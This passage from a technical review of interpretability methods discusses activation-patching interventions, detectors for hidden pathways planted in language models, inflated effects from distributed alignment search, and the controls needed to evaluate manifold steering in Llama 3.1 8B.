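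Whether a departure matters depends on what the researcher claims. If the researcher only wants to control the answer, the third unit is harmless in this example. But Grant and colleagues show that an unusual activation can leave the answer unchanged in one context and change it in another, so they recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

Grant and colleagues also reduced the departures by adding a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less successful. But a smaller departure can still switch on a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

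### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

Detectors for interventions that succeed for the wrong reason are hard to evaluate, because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real model these are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases about a king or a queen. If an intervention succeeds, but the answer flips back when the researchers switch off the planted pathways, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

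Their detector repeats the intervention while keeping the activation of each later feed-forward neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the model's preference for its answer then shrinks, the answer depended on activations outside that range. They scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it rates an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success.

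When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the AUC was 0.82 to 1.00. These scores overstate how well the detector works in general, because it checks for exactly this kind of change. When a harder kind of pathway kept every neuron within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones reached 0.73 to 0.85 in five of the six combinations of model and task, but was no better than chance in the sixth, at 0.48.

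An alternative is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural activations. On the task with "he" and "she", two such measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Successes that came through the wrong mechanism often lay closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the normal pathway often takes a larger one. A natural-looking patched activation is therefore poor evidence that the model processes it in the normal way.

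Training an intervention makes the problem worse. On the same task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways visibly affected individual neurons. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from more than 98% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In all four models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The same criterion detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through the visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through unusual combinations. Hidden pathways that rely on neurons outside their usual range therefore seem to be rare in these tasks, but those that rely on unusual combinations could be common without anyone noticing. The criterion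 also doesn't detect pathways through attention.

Liu and Chen ran DAS on an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, while preventing it from using the direction it would normally find and the leading principal components. DAS still succeeded occasionally on the task with "is" and "are", and about 30% of those successes depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. Because the model had no planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

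### When a part has more effect than the whole

Intervening on the learned direction in the right-hand column of the first table changed the answer by 140.7%, but replacing the whole activation, which contains that direction, changed it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

Let Δ be the change in the activation from one input to the other, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's response to a small change in each number. As long as the output responds roughly in proportion, replacing the whole activation changes it by the dot product w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

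(w · d)(Δ · d)

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ. One effect can therefore exceed the total only if the others combined change the output in the opposite direction.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole change has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.924, 0.383), and patching along it has an effect of 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. The direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. Patching along the halfway direction also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the real inputs never change that coordinate, so the larger effect doesn't mean that this direction isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole change has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is another example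 of the dormant pathway.

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. When all pairs of inputs share the same output direction, the largest effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.207 at 45° and about 3.1 at 79°. Since vectors with many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, large excesses should be common.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how interventions on Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the log-odds of "terrible" against "great" for film reviews. Copying the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as swapping the review. Intervening on a single direction trained by distributed alignment search (DAS) had 3.0 times that effect. Across the six small models with results for this task, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

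DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the intended word becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this objective. They penalised the squared difference from the effect of swapping the input, which treats overshooting and falling short equally. Across fourteen models, the learned effect just before the output came close to the effect of the whole activation. At earlier layers, training toward the effect of the whole activation at that layer also removed most of the excess. The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective.

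Inflated effects can also mislead researchers about where a model does something. DAS with cross-entropy produced an effect at some layers and positions where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. Much of the DAS effect there came from changes in attention. A map of the model based on such results would mark places that don't normally influence the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check for reporting learned effects, and their software library OwnEffect computes the values it needs. The check builds on a comparison with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so no training objective can inflate its effect. Even so, patching only some positions can have a larger effect than swapping the input. In Pythia-410M, for example, patching two words of a review had about 120% of the effect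 of swapping the input. The effect of a learned part should therefore be compared with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, not with a fixed value of 100%.

### What this means for manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they steered Llama 3.1 8B along fitted curves. They fitted the curve to activations alone, so no objective rewarded a large effect. When they worked backwards from the outputs, they targeted particular probabilities, so overshooting would have counted as an error. They also intervened on the activation that passes between layers, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. But other design choices make some of their results look stronger than they are.

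One possible source of the result is the way Wurgaft and colleagues measured distance along the curves. For letters and ages, they drew the curves through the averages in the items' known order. Suppose the averages for ages 20, 21, 22 and 23 are all equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and so are the model's outputs for those ages. Neither space then contains any order. But if we join the ages by straight segments in numerical order, 20 is one step from 21, two from 22 and three from 23 in both spaces. Distances along the two paths then have a correlation of exactly 1, as they would if we used any other order in both spaces. The straight-line distances are all equal, so they cannot predict distance along the path.

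The example shows that the near-perfect correlation along the curves is weak evidence that Llama's ages have an order, and that the much lower correlation for straight-line distance adds little. The ages may still have an order. Comparing straight-line distances in both spaces would avoid the problem, because neither set of distances would depend on an order.

The case for weekdays and months is better because the researchers took the order from the items' angles in the first two principal components instead of from the calendar. But the distances along both curves still rise together, because each is a sum of steps. For weekdays, the researchers also added four points on the curve between every pair of days, which turned seven averages into 91 points without adding data. They left out pairs of points from the same stretch between two days, which would have inflated the correlation. Many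 of the remaining distances still share parts of the same curve, because stretches such as Monday to Thursday and Tuesday to Friday overlap.

The researchers picked layer 28 of 32 to make sure the geometry was complete, but only a few layers remain after it to turn the activation into probabilities. The average activation for Wednesday must therefore already contain most of what determines the output, including the smaller probabilities of Tuesday and Thursday. Some resemblance between activations and outputs would be likely at this point in almost any network.

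The steering result follows partly from how the curve was drawn. Between Tuesday and Friday, the curve passes exactly through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday. If pasting in Wednesday's average makes the model answer "Wednesday", any path through that average will produce the same answer at that point, even a zigzag of straight segments. Only the stretches between the averages test the smooth curve itself. It isn't clear that those stretches are natural, since Gupta and colleagues found no ordinary activations between the clusters for the days. Another reason for caution is that closeness to natural activations did not identify the right mechanism in Liu and Chen's tests.

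The search that worked backwards had limited room to find anything unnatural. It could change only the 32 leading principal components, out of 4,096 dimensions. Activations for the 49 weekday questions can vary in at most 48 directions, so these components probably contain most of the natural variation. Before calculating R², the researchers also projected each path onto the few directions that account for 99% of the curve's variance, so departures from the curve in other directions did not lower the score. However, the search began from the straight line and still moved towards the curve, which supports their result.

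In the experiment with the car in the valley, what the paper calls behaviour is not the network's output. The researchers calculated a probability for each position of the car from the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position:

probability ∝ e^(−distance/0.5)

If an activation is at distance 1 from the average for one position and distance 2 from the average for another, the first position therefore gets e² (about 7.4) times the probability of the second. The reported correlation of 0.996 between activations and "behaviour" is between distances among activations and a function of such distances. Recovering the curve from this behaviour mostly means inverting the researchers' own formula. The predicted video frames are better evidence, because the network itself produces them.

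### What the straight line controls for

The comparison with straight-line steering still rules out some explanations. Both paths have the same start and end, and the researchers used the same layer and questions for both. The route must therefore contribute to the smoother change along the curve, which can't be explained by layer 28's strong influence on the answer or by how well the averages for Tuesday and Friday work alone.

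But the straight line differs from the curve in more than shape. It misses the averages for the days in between, replaces more of the activation, and passes close to the centre of the loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, Tuesday and Friday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the line between them would be 22% of the radius from the centre. The model might answer badly there because any signal about the day is weak, whatever the shape of the natural path.

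### Controls, in order

Researchers should first patch the whole state, copying the complete activation from a question whose answer is Wednesday into other questions at the same layer and position. If this makes the model answer "Wednesday" 85% of the time, the curve's Wednesday point should be judged against that rate. A rate of 97% for the curve would suggest that averaging, or replacing only some components, had strengthened the effect. If copying the whole activation has no effect, getting the answer "Wednesday" by replacing part of it is not evidence that the model normally uses that layer and position.

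Next, the researcher can shuffle the order of the items, refit both curves and repeat the analysis. Seven days have only 360 circular orders, few enough to try them all. If the shuffled curves produce nearly the same correlation, most of it comes from adding up steps. In the steering test, a shuffled curve still passes through every day's average, so the researcher should compare the stretches between the averages. If the calendar order is special, outputs along those stretches should stay closer to the model's ordinary outputs on the calendar curve than on the shuffled curves.

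Random curves of the same length as the fitted curve test whether any detour would work. They should share its endpoints, stay within the same components and keep about the same distance from the centre, but bend in random directions. If they work as well as the fitted curve, the straight line probably failed because it passed too close to the centre. If they fail as the straight line did, the fitted curve's route matters.

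Repeating the experiment at earlier layers reduces the resemblance between activations and outputs. Feucht and colleagues could reliably find the circle of answers at the last position only from layers 22 to 25, so the experiment could be run somewhat earlier than layer 28. Steering the starting day at its own token would be a stronger test. In "two days after Tuesday", moving the starting day along its curve from Tuesday to Friday should move the answer from Thursday through Friday and Saturday to Sunday. The activation would then represent a different day from the output, so a simple resemblance between them could not explain the result.

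Finally, the curve should work on items that weren't used to fit it. Wurgaft and colleagues drew their 16 test questions from the same set they had used to calculate the averages, so new questions would already be an improvement. Leaving out whole items is harder with weekdays, because removing one leaves a gap of more than 100° in the circle, but the 91 ages allow a good test. A researcher could fit the curve without the ages 40 to 49, steer to the point where 45 should be, and see whether the model answers "45".
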